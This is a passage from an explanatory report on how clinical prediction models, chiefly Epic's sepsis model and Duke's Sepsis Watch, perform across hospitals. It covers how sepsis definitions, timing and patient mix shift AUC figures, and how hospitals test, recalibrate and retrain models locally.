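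### The first version at Michigan

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their hospital, which had supplied no training data. They used the hospital's alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
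| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich quotes the company in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* as saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more cases, and it could not have raised the AUC.

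The company also argued that live alerts would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom the model had flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. This is a better argument, since these are the patients an alert is meant to help. They made up 7% of all patients with sepsis, though some news reports wrongly described them as 7% of those whom doctors missed. Still, staff would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to find each of them.

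Epic also objected to the researchers' description of the model as secret. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes a representative who said that customers can see the full formula and its inputs.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures exists at least partly because the two sides measured different things, as Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of two federal agencies and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that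 matters to patients.

### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics. These orders go into the health record, where a model can use them as inputs. The model's score then rises because the doctor already suspects sepsis, so the alert adds little new information.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. They calculated the first version's performance three times, using fewer of its scores each time.

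| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row covers the same model, hospital and patients. The first row includes scores from after the onset of sepsis, when a prediction is too late to be useful. The last row includes only scores from which a doctor could have learned something new, and on those the model did no better than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, the first order came before the patient met the criteria.

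Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 happened because the model had less data at the time of the first order. The record then contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that drop of 0.09 reflects the difficulty of predicting earlier, the other 0.06 of the Epic model's drop probably reflects its dependence on what doctors had done.

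The method may explain the AUC below 0.5, which would normally mean that the model ranks healthy patients above sick ones. Patients with sepsis tend to get these orders early in their stay, so the analysis cuts off their scores sooner and leaves them fewer chances to reach a high maximum.

Differences in timing can look like differences between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's first version. The lowest is the Michigan figure for scores before any order. The highest matches the result of a study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, cited by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Neither figure is much help to a hospital in comparing its patients with those elsewhere.

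Real differences in hospital routine would have a similar effect. If doctors at one hospital order cultures an hour before patients meet the sepsis criteria and doctors at another order them an hour after, the first hospital's records will contain stronger clues before the official onset. The same model would score higher there without warning anyone earlier.

### Nine hospitals, one formula

Comparing hospitals is more informative when one team applies the same method to all of them. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the first version of the model this way at nine hospitals in one network, using encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The researchers later gave the results for each hospital to Patel, Crusco and colleagues for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally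 Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026).

| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

Chance explains almost none of the variation between hospitals because the number of patients was so large. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

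Prevalence alone does not change the AUC, so the likely cause is that hospitals with more sepsis also have sicker patients overall. A patient recovering from chemotherapy may have a fever, a fast heart rate and abnormal blood counts without having sepsis. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from other problems in such patients and that the model may be most useful at hospitals with less severe illness.

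The correlation between AUC and the share of patients with sepsis depends heavily on two hospitals, A and B. It is −0.80 across all nine hospitals but only −0.21 without those two. Hospital H also has a lower AUC than hospital E despite its lower sepsis rate. Since A and B may differ from the others in many ways, nine hospitals are too few to show which feature of their patients matters most.

Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan. The mean AUC was 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, but five of the 11 results fall outside that interval. Patel and colleagues estimate that 99.7% of the variation between the results is not due to chance. The standard deviation of the 11 AUCs is about 0.06, which gives a prediction interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.80 for a new hospital. This prediction interval is based on fewer than 11 hospitals, because the two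 Michigan studies cover overlapping periods at the same hospital.

The alert rate also varies. At Michigan, the threshold of 6 produced alerts in 18% of hospital stays. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports alerts in 4.9% of 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Texas, using the same threshold. Most emergency department patients are less ill than patients in hospital beds, so the same formula would be expected to produce alerts less often.

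### The second version in four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by Wong, Currey and colleagues in February 2026, tested the second version of the model on 227,091 encounters. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large academic hospital. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whatever their ability to pay. The researchers used one definition of sepsis throughout and set each health system's threshold so that the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

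| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median stay | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
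| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every system. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so at one system it slightly exceeded the top of the range Epic had given for it. These figures include people who only visited the emergency department, while the 2021 Michigan study covered admitted patients, so the rise from 0.63 to 0.82 at Michigan overstates the model's improvement.

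All four systems had tuned the second version on their own past records before using it. As this report uses the terms, this was an internal test on later patients, whereas the tests of the first version were external. It does not show how the model would perform at a hospital that skipped the tuning. The tuning also left each system with a differently adjusted model, which is probably one reason the thresholds differ so much. A score of 20 would raise an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

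#### Why the system with fewer cases has more reliable alerts

A lower prevalence normally makes alerts less reliable. MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's share of sepsis cases, yet a higher proportion of its alerts were correct. The counts per 1,000 patients explain why:

| Per 1,000 patients | Michigan | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 41 | 18 |
| Correct alerts (60% of them) | 25 | 11 |
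| Patients without sepsis | 959 | 982 |
| False alerts (17% and 4% of them) | 163 | 39 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 21% |

Wong and colleagues report 20% for MetroHealth, because the specificity there was slightly below the rounded 96%. The two influences are easier to compare in terms of odds:

odds of sepsis after an alert = odds before the alert × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

Before an alert, a patient's odds of sepsis are about 2.4 times as high at Michigan as at MetroHealth. An alert multiplies those odds by 3.5 (0.60/0.17) at Michigan and by 15 (0.60/0.04) at MetroHealth. Alerts are therefore more likely to be correct at MetroHealth, where sepsis is less common but the model's specificity is higher. If MetroHealth had the same specificity as Michigan, only 6% of its alerts would be correct.

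Sepsis is nearly twice as common at Oregon as at Emory, but the rate of false alerts is also about twice as high, so the alert's positive predictive value is almost the same at both hospitals.

#### Cases that the 60% leaves out

The second version is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless the laboratory has returned a complete blood count. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded these early scores, along with patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. These exclusions removed 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory, 15% at Oregon, 20% at MetroHealth and 30% at Michigan.

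A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining cases amounts to detecting 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Doctors may have recognised many of the excluded patients on arrival, so alerts might not have helped those patients. But the example shows that a hospital's laboratory routine can limit a model as much as the hospital's patients do.

#### Counting every score

Results for individual scores are worse. At the same thresholds, staff would have to evaluate between 24 (Emory) and 69 (Michigan) alerts to find one that came within the four hours before sepsis. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones are still false.

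The ranking of the health systems can also change with the method of analysis. When Wong and colleagues counted every score and checked whether sepsis developed at any later point in the stay, the AUC was 0.72 at Michigan, 0.76 at Emory, 0.79 at Oregon and 0.83 at MetroHealth. Emory ranks below Oregon in this analysis, although it ranks higher when each patient counts once. Patients with long stays supply most of the scores, so counting every score gives much less weight to the brief emergency visits that make up most of Emory's encounters.

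#### Whether the second version gives earlier warning

Wong and colleagues repeated their test using only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. The AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 at Michigan and 0.90 at MetroHealth. Half of the correct alerts came at least 1.4 hours before the first order at Emory and at least 7.1 hours before it at Michigan. The second version therefore seems to depend much less than the first on the doctor's suspicion.

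A different kind of feedback could still have inflated the results, because staff at all four systems could see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. The researchers found no rise in the rate of sepsis after the second version went live, which suggests this effect was small.

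### How patient mix moves the AUC

Dutta and colleagues avoided the feedback problem by running the second version without showing its scores to clinicians. The software scored adult patients at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, for about five and a half months in 2024. The health system had trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters from 2023.

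The AUC over all 198,494 encounters was 0.89. It varied widely with how patients had entered the hospital and whether they stayed:

| Route | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, then sent home | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 |
| Emergency department, then admitted | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 |
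| All encounters | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 |

The last row also includes 1,397 maternity patients, only one of whom had sepsis. Three-quarters of the sepsis cases were among patients admitted through the emergency department, and the model ranked patients least well in that group.

The overall figure is so much higher because it includes comparisons between groups. Based on the case counts, only about 20% of the pairs in the pooled AUC compare two patients who took the same route. For the overall AUC to reach 0.89, the model must have ranked about 92% of the other pairs correctly. More than half of all pairs compare an admitted patient who had sepsis with a patient who didn't and went home from the emergency department. Ward staff need the model to rank patients who are all ill enough to need a bed, which is harder than ranking someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis.

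The same model on the same patients could therefore produce an AUC of 0.75 or 0.89, depending on whether the researchers include people who went home. This probably explains much of the difference between the four systems in the February study. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of the encounters lasted no more than about five hours, and these short visits gave the model easy comparisons. At Michigan and Oregon, the typical patient stayed for about a day. Short visits are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Michigan also had the lowest AUC when the researchers counted each score separately.

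Wong and colleagues suggest that results also differ because of where sepsis begins. Cases that begin outside the hospital tend to be easier to predict than those that develop during a stay, when the patient already has other problems. The two systems with higher AUCs had a larger share of cases that began in the emergency department.

At Mass General Brigham, the model also performed worse among sicker patients. Emergency department nurses assign each patient a level of urgency, and the AUC was 0.74 among patients who needed immediate attention, 0.86 in the next group and 0.88 in the one after that. When Dutta and colleagues tested how well individual scores predicted sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly all intensive-care patients have abnormal vital signs, so their scores lie closer together.

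The signs of sepsis may also differ between departments. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables examined were statistically significantly associated with sepsis, but in intensive care only 38% were. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine services. Some of this contrast may come from the number of patients, since a weak association is easier to detect in a larger group. Simple scores with fixed rules became less accurate where their variables were less predictive, while machine-learning models lost less accuracy.

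COVID-19 changed the mix of patients at many hospitals within weeks, but Epic's formula stayed the same. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts rose sharply at 24 hospitals in four health systems, even though the hospitals had cancelled operations and had fewer patients. Kamran and colleagues cite evidence that the model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well. The increase in alerts was therefore probably due mostly to a general rise in scores, which put more patients above a fixed alert threshold.

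### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying a rule to health records. American hospitals encounter at least three of these rules. Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research, requires signs of suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) and worsening organ function. SEP-1, which the government uses to judge the quality of hospital care, relies on signs of inflammation, such as an abnormal temperature or heart rate, and organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, designed for public health statistics, requires a culture, organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment.

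Dutta and colleagues applied all three to the same encounters and the same scores:

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUC, all encounters | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUC, admitted through the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold | 11% | 7% | 6% |

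Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the choice of definition changes the AUC by 0.15, more than the 0.10 difference between the best and worst of the four health systems in the February study. Two hospitals that used different definitions could conclude that the model works better at one of them when it works equally well at both.

The model was trained to predict Sepsis-3, but its AUC was highest for SEP-1. One likely reason is that SEP-1 depends on abnormal vital signs and laboratory results, which are among the model's inputs. Another is that onset comes later under SEP-1, so the model has more time to reach a high score. The AUC was lowest for the Adult Sepsis Event, which has the earliest onset. Alerts were still most often correct for Sepsis-3, because the most patients meet that definition.

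The definition of sepsis also affects which patients can count as cases. Among people who went home from the emergency department, 374 had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 rule but only six by the Adult Sepsis Event rule. The latter requires sustained antibiotic treatment, which is rarely on record for someone who leaves after a few hours.

Even when researchers use the same definition of sepsis, they can disagree about when it began. Wong and colleagues dated onset to when a patient first met the Sepsis-3 criteria, whereas Dutta and colleagues dated it to the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first. Dutta and colleagues found that leaving out scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUC for Sepsis-3. This encouraging result was almost guaranteed, because their definition of onset had already excluded most of those scores. When they instead left out scores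 from after the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The precision of the alerts also rose, which suggests that this analysis covered a sicker group of patients, so the fall in AUC may reflect patient mix as well as timing.

### Sepsis Watch and other steadier results

Some sepsis models give similar results at different sites. Sepsis Watch is a neural network that Duke University trained on its own patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used since 2018. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. This was an external test, unlike the tests of Epic's second version.

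| Emergency department | AUC | Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | Sensitivity at 20% positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 24% | 76% |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 23% | 71% |
| Green | 0.960 | 16% | 27% |
| Wadsworth | 0.928 | 20% | 61% |

The AUCs are all high, close together, and similar to those at Duke, where the model scored 0.88 on held-out patients and 0.94 on patients from a later period. This is good evidence that a sepsis model can work in another state, several years later, and on a different kind of patient.

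The other two columns vary more. The Green department had the highest AUC, but if alerts were set so that one in five was correct, they would catch only 27% of sepsis cases there, compared with 76% at Akron City. The likely reason is that sepsis is less common at Green, which is not attached to a hospital.

The test was also easier than some tests of Epic's model. All the patients started in an emergency department, where most people are not seriously ill, and the researchers used only the first 36 hours of each encounter. The four departments belong to one health system, so they may differ less than four unrelated hospitals would. The study used Duke's own definition of sepsis, and Duke researchers took part in it. The AUCs of Sepsis Watch and the Epic model are therefore not directly comparable.

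Results at Mass General Brigham also varied little between types of hospital. With the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.88 at the two academic centres, 0.90 at the five community hospitals and 0.89 at the two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Sepsis was more than four times as common at the academic centres as at the critical access hospitals (3.9% against 0.9%), so a higher prevalence does not always come with a much lower AUC. However, one training set covered the whole system, and each figure combines several hospitals, so it could hide a failure at one of them. The gap was wider with the Adult Sepsis Event definition, with an AUC of 0.82 at the academic centres and 0.87 at the community hospitals.

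### Intensive care in other countries

Tests across national borders have mostly used intensive-care records, and they show larger drops in performance. One neural network trained on records from a Boston hospital predicted sepsis within the next six hours with an AUC of 0.84 on other patients from the same collection, but 0.67 on 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin.

Intensive care units in both Boston and Berlin lack the easy comparisons with people who are about to go home, so this cannot explain the drop. Differences in treatment, record-keeping and patients are all possible causes. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, which tests another network on American and European patients, cites death rates from septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, that range from 26% in Australia to over 40% in Europe. This gap suggests that patients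 given this diagnosis are sicker in some places than in others, or that their care differs.

Combining models from several places may reduce the loss in performance at new hospitals. Valan and colleagues describe an international study in which Moor and colleagues pooled the predictions of models trained on different intensive-care datasets. The AUC was 0.84 on internal tests and 0.76 on datasets not used for training. Further training on a small set of patients from the new site improved the external results, but they remained below the internal ones.

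## Testing and adapting a model at each hospital

A hospital can test a model on its own patients before anyone acts on the model's scores. If the results are poor, the staff can often adjust the model instead of rejecting it. Both the test and most adjustments require patients with the relevant disease, but small hospitals see few of them.

### Running a local test

A local test starts with a silent run, in which the software scores current patients without showing staff the scores. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* places this step between a test on old records and use at the bedside. A test on old records can miss faults in the live data supply. If the laboratory renames its lactate test, for example, the live model may stop receiving lactate values, even though a hand-cleaned research file still contains them.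 The scores stay hidden because alerts would lead doctors to test or treat some patients differently, which would change the outcomes the model is predicting.

Before looking at any results, the hospital writes down what counts as a case, when a case begins and which scores count. At Mass General Brigham, the choice among three definitions of sepsis changed the AUC by up to 0.15 in one group of patients, so a hospital that chose afterwards could pick the definition that made the model look best. Experts can also disagree about what counts as a case. Van Calster and colleagues describe seven radiologists who looked for pneumonia on the same 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52.

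The hospital then has to wait for cases. At a prevalence of 2%, the usual minimum of 100 cases means about 5,000 patients:

| Patients per month | Cases per month | Time to 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 5 months |
| 250 | 5 | 20 months |
| 100 | 2 | 50 months |

The last row is realistic for a very small hospital. A hospital with 25 beds, 60% occupancy and an average stay of four days admits about 114 patients a month. The times are averages, so a hospital with five cases a month has only an even chance of reaching 100 in 20 months and needs nearly two years for a 95% chance.

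Some problems show up much sooner. After six months, the hospital with 250 patients a month has seen about 30 cases. If the model predicted 60, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so the staff know that the predicted risks are too high. They can also measure the number of alerts within weeks, because every patient counts towards it. Sensitivity takes the longest to measure. If the model detects 16 of the first 20 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If it detects 80 of the first 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%.

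Suppose that after 20 months this hospital has its 100 cases and the AUC is 0.90. The model predicted 200 cases, twice the actual number. The staff compare three thresholds:

| Threshold | Cases flagged (of 100) | False alerts (of 4,900 patients) | Alerts per month | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85 | 980 | 53 | 8% |
| Middle | 70 | 490 | 28 | 13% |
| High | 50 | 147 | 10 | 25% |

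Moving from the low threshold to the middle one spares the staff 490 false alerts but misses 15 more cases, which is about 33 false alerts avoided for each additional missed case. This may be a bad trade if an alert means that a nurse looks in on the patient, and a good one if it means a course of antibiotics. The threshold the staff choose will look slightly better on these patients than on later ones because they chose it to suit these patients, so they should check it again on the next few months of data.

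Someone also has to establish who had the disease. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each of 5,000 records would need about 830 hours. Reviewing every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest takes less time, but the result is much less precise. At the middle threshold, the doctor would review 560 flagged patients and perhaps 500 of the 4,440 others. Three missed cases in the sample would suggest about 27 missed cases in total and a sensitivity of 72%. But with so few in the sample, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 78, which puts the sensitivity between 47% and 93%.

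### Why the test has to be repeated

A model that fits a hospital today may not fit it in a few years. Van Calster and colleagues describe several models for predicting kidney injury that researchers built with 2003 patient data from American veterans' hospitals and followed until 2012. The AUC stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overstated the risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

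EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of death after heart surgery, drifted further. Researchers applied it to 317,292 operations performed in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, but 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, but 2.8% died. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the change.

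Once the alerts are live, later tests become harder to interpret. Suppose a model correctly predicts 100 complications and the alerts help doctors prevent 40 of them. The records then show 60 complications, and the model seems to overstate the risk. If the hospital corrected the model to match those records, some patients similar to those the alerts had protected would no longer trigger one. The hospital cannot distinguish this effect from ordinary drift using outcomes alone. It would need to compare outcomes with those of patients whose alerts the staff did not see, but withholding alerts may be hard to justify if they work.

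### New thresholds

A new threshold changes which patients trigger an alert but not their scores, so the ranking of patients stays the same and any wrong predicted risks stay wrong. If the hospital wants 28 alerts a month, it can set the threshold from the scores alone, but if it wants to catch 80% of cases, it has to wait for diagnoses to show which patients were cases.

### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects the predicted risks with a formula that the hospital fits to its own patients. The usual version works on the logit of the risk p, which is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For hospital s, the corrected risk p′ satisfies

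logit p′ = a_s + b_s · logit p.

The intercept a_s moves all the risks up or down, and the slope b_s spreads them out or draws them together. Logistic regression estimates both, using the model's logits as the only input to predict local outcomes. If b_s is 1, the formula multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. The correction for a change in prevalence from 10% to 2%, which multiplied the odds by 0.18, is the case where a_s = −1.69 and b_s = 1.

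The table shows the effect of moving the risks down, with and without a change of slope:

| Original risk | a_s = −1, b_s = 1 | a_s = −1, b_s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 90% | 76.8% | 52.5% |

A correction with a slope of 0.5 lowers the highest predicted risks a lot and raises the lowest slightly. A hospital needs this kind of correction when a model is overconfident. The COVID-19 model that Van Calster and colleagues describe had an average slope of 0.50 across 24 groups of patients, with a prediction interval from 0.34 to 0.66. It was evidently overconfident almost everywhere, so its developers could have corrected much of that error once for all hospitals. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths varied far more between sites, and correcting it required local data.

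As long as the slope is positive, the correction keeps a hospital's patients in the same order of predicted risk, so the hospital's AUC cannot change. A pooled AUC over several hospitals can change, because each hospital has its own a_s and b_s, and the correction may reorder patients from different hospitals. A developer could therefore report a better pooled AUC after local recalibration, even though the ranking of patients within each hospital had not improved.

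A single recalibration formula also cannot correct errors that differ within the hospital. If a model overstates risk on the wards and understates it in the emergency department, the formula may make the hospital's predicted total match the actual total while the risks in both departments remain wrong. The hospital could fit a formula for each department, but would have fewer cases for each one. Even with 100 cases and only a_s to estimate, the correction to the odds is uncertain by about 20% in either direction. With 20 cases, the right factor could be about a third lower or 50% higher than the estimate.

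### Retraining

Retraining on local patients changes the model's parameters, so unlike a new threshold or recalibration, it can improve how the model ranks patients. In Camelyon17, adding one slide from the fifth hospital to the training data improved accuracy there considerably. Hospitals that use Epic's second sepsis model can tune it on their own records. For tissue slides, correcting a foundation model's features with ComBat is a simpler alternative to retraining, though its results were mixed.

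A retrained model may also learn local habits. It may treat a bedside X-ray or an order for a lactate test as a sign of illness, which works until the hospital buys new machines or changes its rules for ordering tests. It can also learn the hospital's mistakes. Suppose doctors overlook a third of the sepsis cases among the oldest patients. The training data then records those patients as not having sepsis, and the model learns to underestimate the risk for similar patients. A local test would not expose the error, because it compares the model's predictions with the same faulty records.

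### How much the adjustments gain

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared three ways of using a ready-made model to screen patients for COVID-19 in four English hospital groups. They used the model unchanged, with a threshold set on local data, and after further training on local patients. Further training worked best, with average AUCs between 0.87 and 0.93. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who did not have the disease, was above 95.9% with every method. This value tends to be high when few patients are infected. At a prevalence of 4%, even a program that never flagged anyone would reach 96%.

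*Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models* (Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues, 2004) compared recalibration with retraining, using a published formula for the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. The researchers updated the formula on samples from a trial of 40,830 patients and tested each version on other patients from the same trial. The samples ranged from 200 patients with 14 deaths to 10,000 patients with 700 deaths. Simple recalibration was preferable to re-estimating the formula's weights unless the sample was fairly large, and even then the researchers advised pulling the new weights back towards the recalibrated ones.

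The two results are compatible. Retraining helps more when there are many local cases, but with only a few dozen it may fit chance patterns and make the model worse. The heart attack formula had only a few inputs, so its thresholds for "fairly large" do not apply to a neural network. A network that starts with good general features may need few local examples, as the Camelyon17 slide suggests, or it may need many more.

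### Whether local tests should replace external ones

Researchers disagree about what hospitals and journals should demand before anyone uses a model. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model before using it and keep testing it afterwards, because good results at one outside hospital do not guarantee good results at the next. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, notes growing calls for this approach.

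Van Calster and colleagues agree that a hospital should run its own test first, but they conclude that models also need more external tests, at many sites, so that researchers can measure how much performance varies. They object to calling a model "validated" after one external test, or because its AUC passed a threshold such as 0.7 or 0.8. They also question journals that require every new model to come with "an external validation", because researchers can meet that requirement by publishing results only from the one hospital where the model did well. Even good results at dozens of varied sites would not guarantee success at another site, or at the same sites in later years. Collins and colleagues add that readers may take the word "validated" to mean that a model is approved for use in patients.

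External tests can also reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut that works in every test at one hospital but may fail on another hospital's data. They can also give a hospital evidence for choosing between products before it installs any of them. Failures are common enough to be worth finding early. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning studies in which almost a quarter reported a performance drop of more than 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they tested on external data.

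The strongest argument for keeping multi-site tests comes from hospitals with few cases. Suppose a small hospital tests the head-injury model whose average c-index was 0.77 at 35 European hospitals, with a standard deviation between hospitals of τ = 0.085. It has only 20 deaths among 1,000 patients and measures a value of 0.65, with a standard error σ of about 0.067. The best estimate of the true value combines the two sources:

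estimate = w · 0.65 + (1 − w) · 0.77, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here w is about 0.62, so the estimate is 0.70. If the 35 hospitals had varied less, with a τ of 0.03, w would be only 0.17 and the estimate would be 0.75. With several hundred local deaths, σ would be so small that the other hospitals' results would hardly affect the estimate.

This suggests that how much local testing a hospital needs depends on how much the model's performance varies among other hospitals, which only multi-site tests can show. Local data should count more for calibration than for the AUC, because calibration usually varies more between hospitals. Replacing external tests entirely with local ones would mostly harm small hospitals, which have the least data of their own. The case for external tests is much weaker for a model that one hospital builds and uses only for itself. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence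 Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* likewise treats tests across institutions as most important when others will use the model.

### How many hospitals test their models

Many American hospitals that use predictive models say they test them locally. In a survey analysis by Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias, meaning differences in performance between groups of patients. Healthcare Dive reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models.

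Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed two years of the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital information technology. They give higher figures, partly because they also count hospitals that checked only some of their models:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
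| Checked accuracy of at least some models | 80% | 82% |
| Checked accuracy of most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Checked bias in most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored most or all models after introducing them | Not asked | 58% |

The trend is encouraging, but it is hard to judge the quality of the tests from these answers. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and one person, typically the chief information officer, answered for each. A hospital could count either a 20-month silent run or an afternoon reviewing a vendor's spreadsheet as a check. Another 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy.

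In the same survey, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The figure was 96% for hospitals with more than 400 beds and 59% for those with fewer than 100. Among hospitals using predictive AI, small and independent ones were also less likely to test it locally. A large system can spread the cost of one data team over many hospitals, but a test on patients from the whole system may miss a failure at its smallest hospital. Four in five hospitals using predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their health record system, so a hospital without its own data team may depend on the seller to assess the product.

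### How many manufacturers report results from several sites

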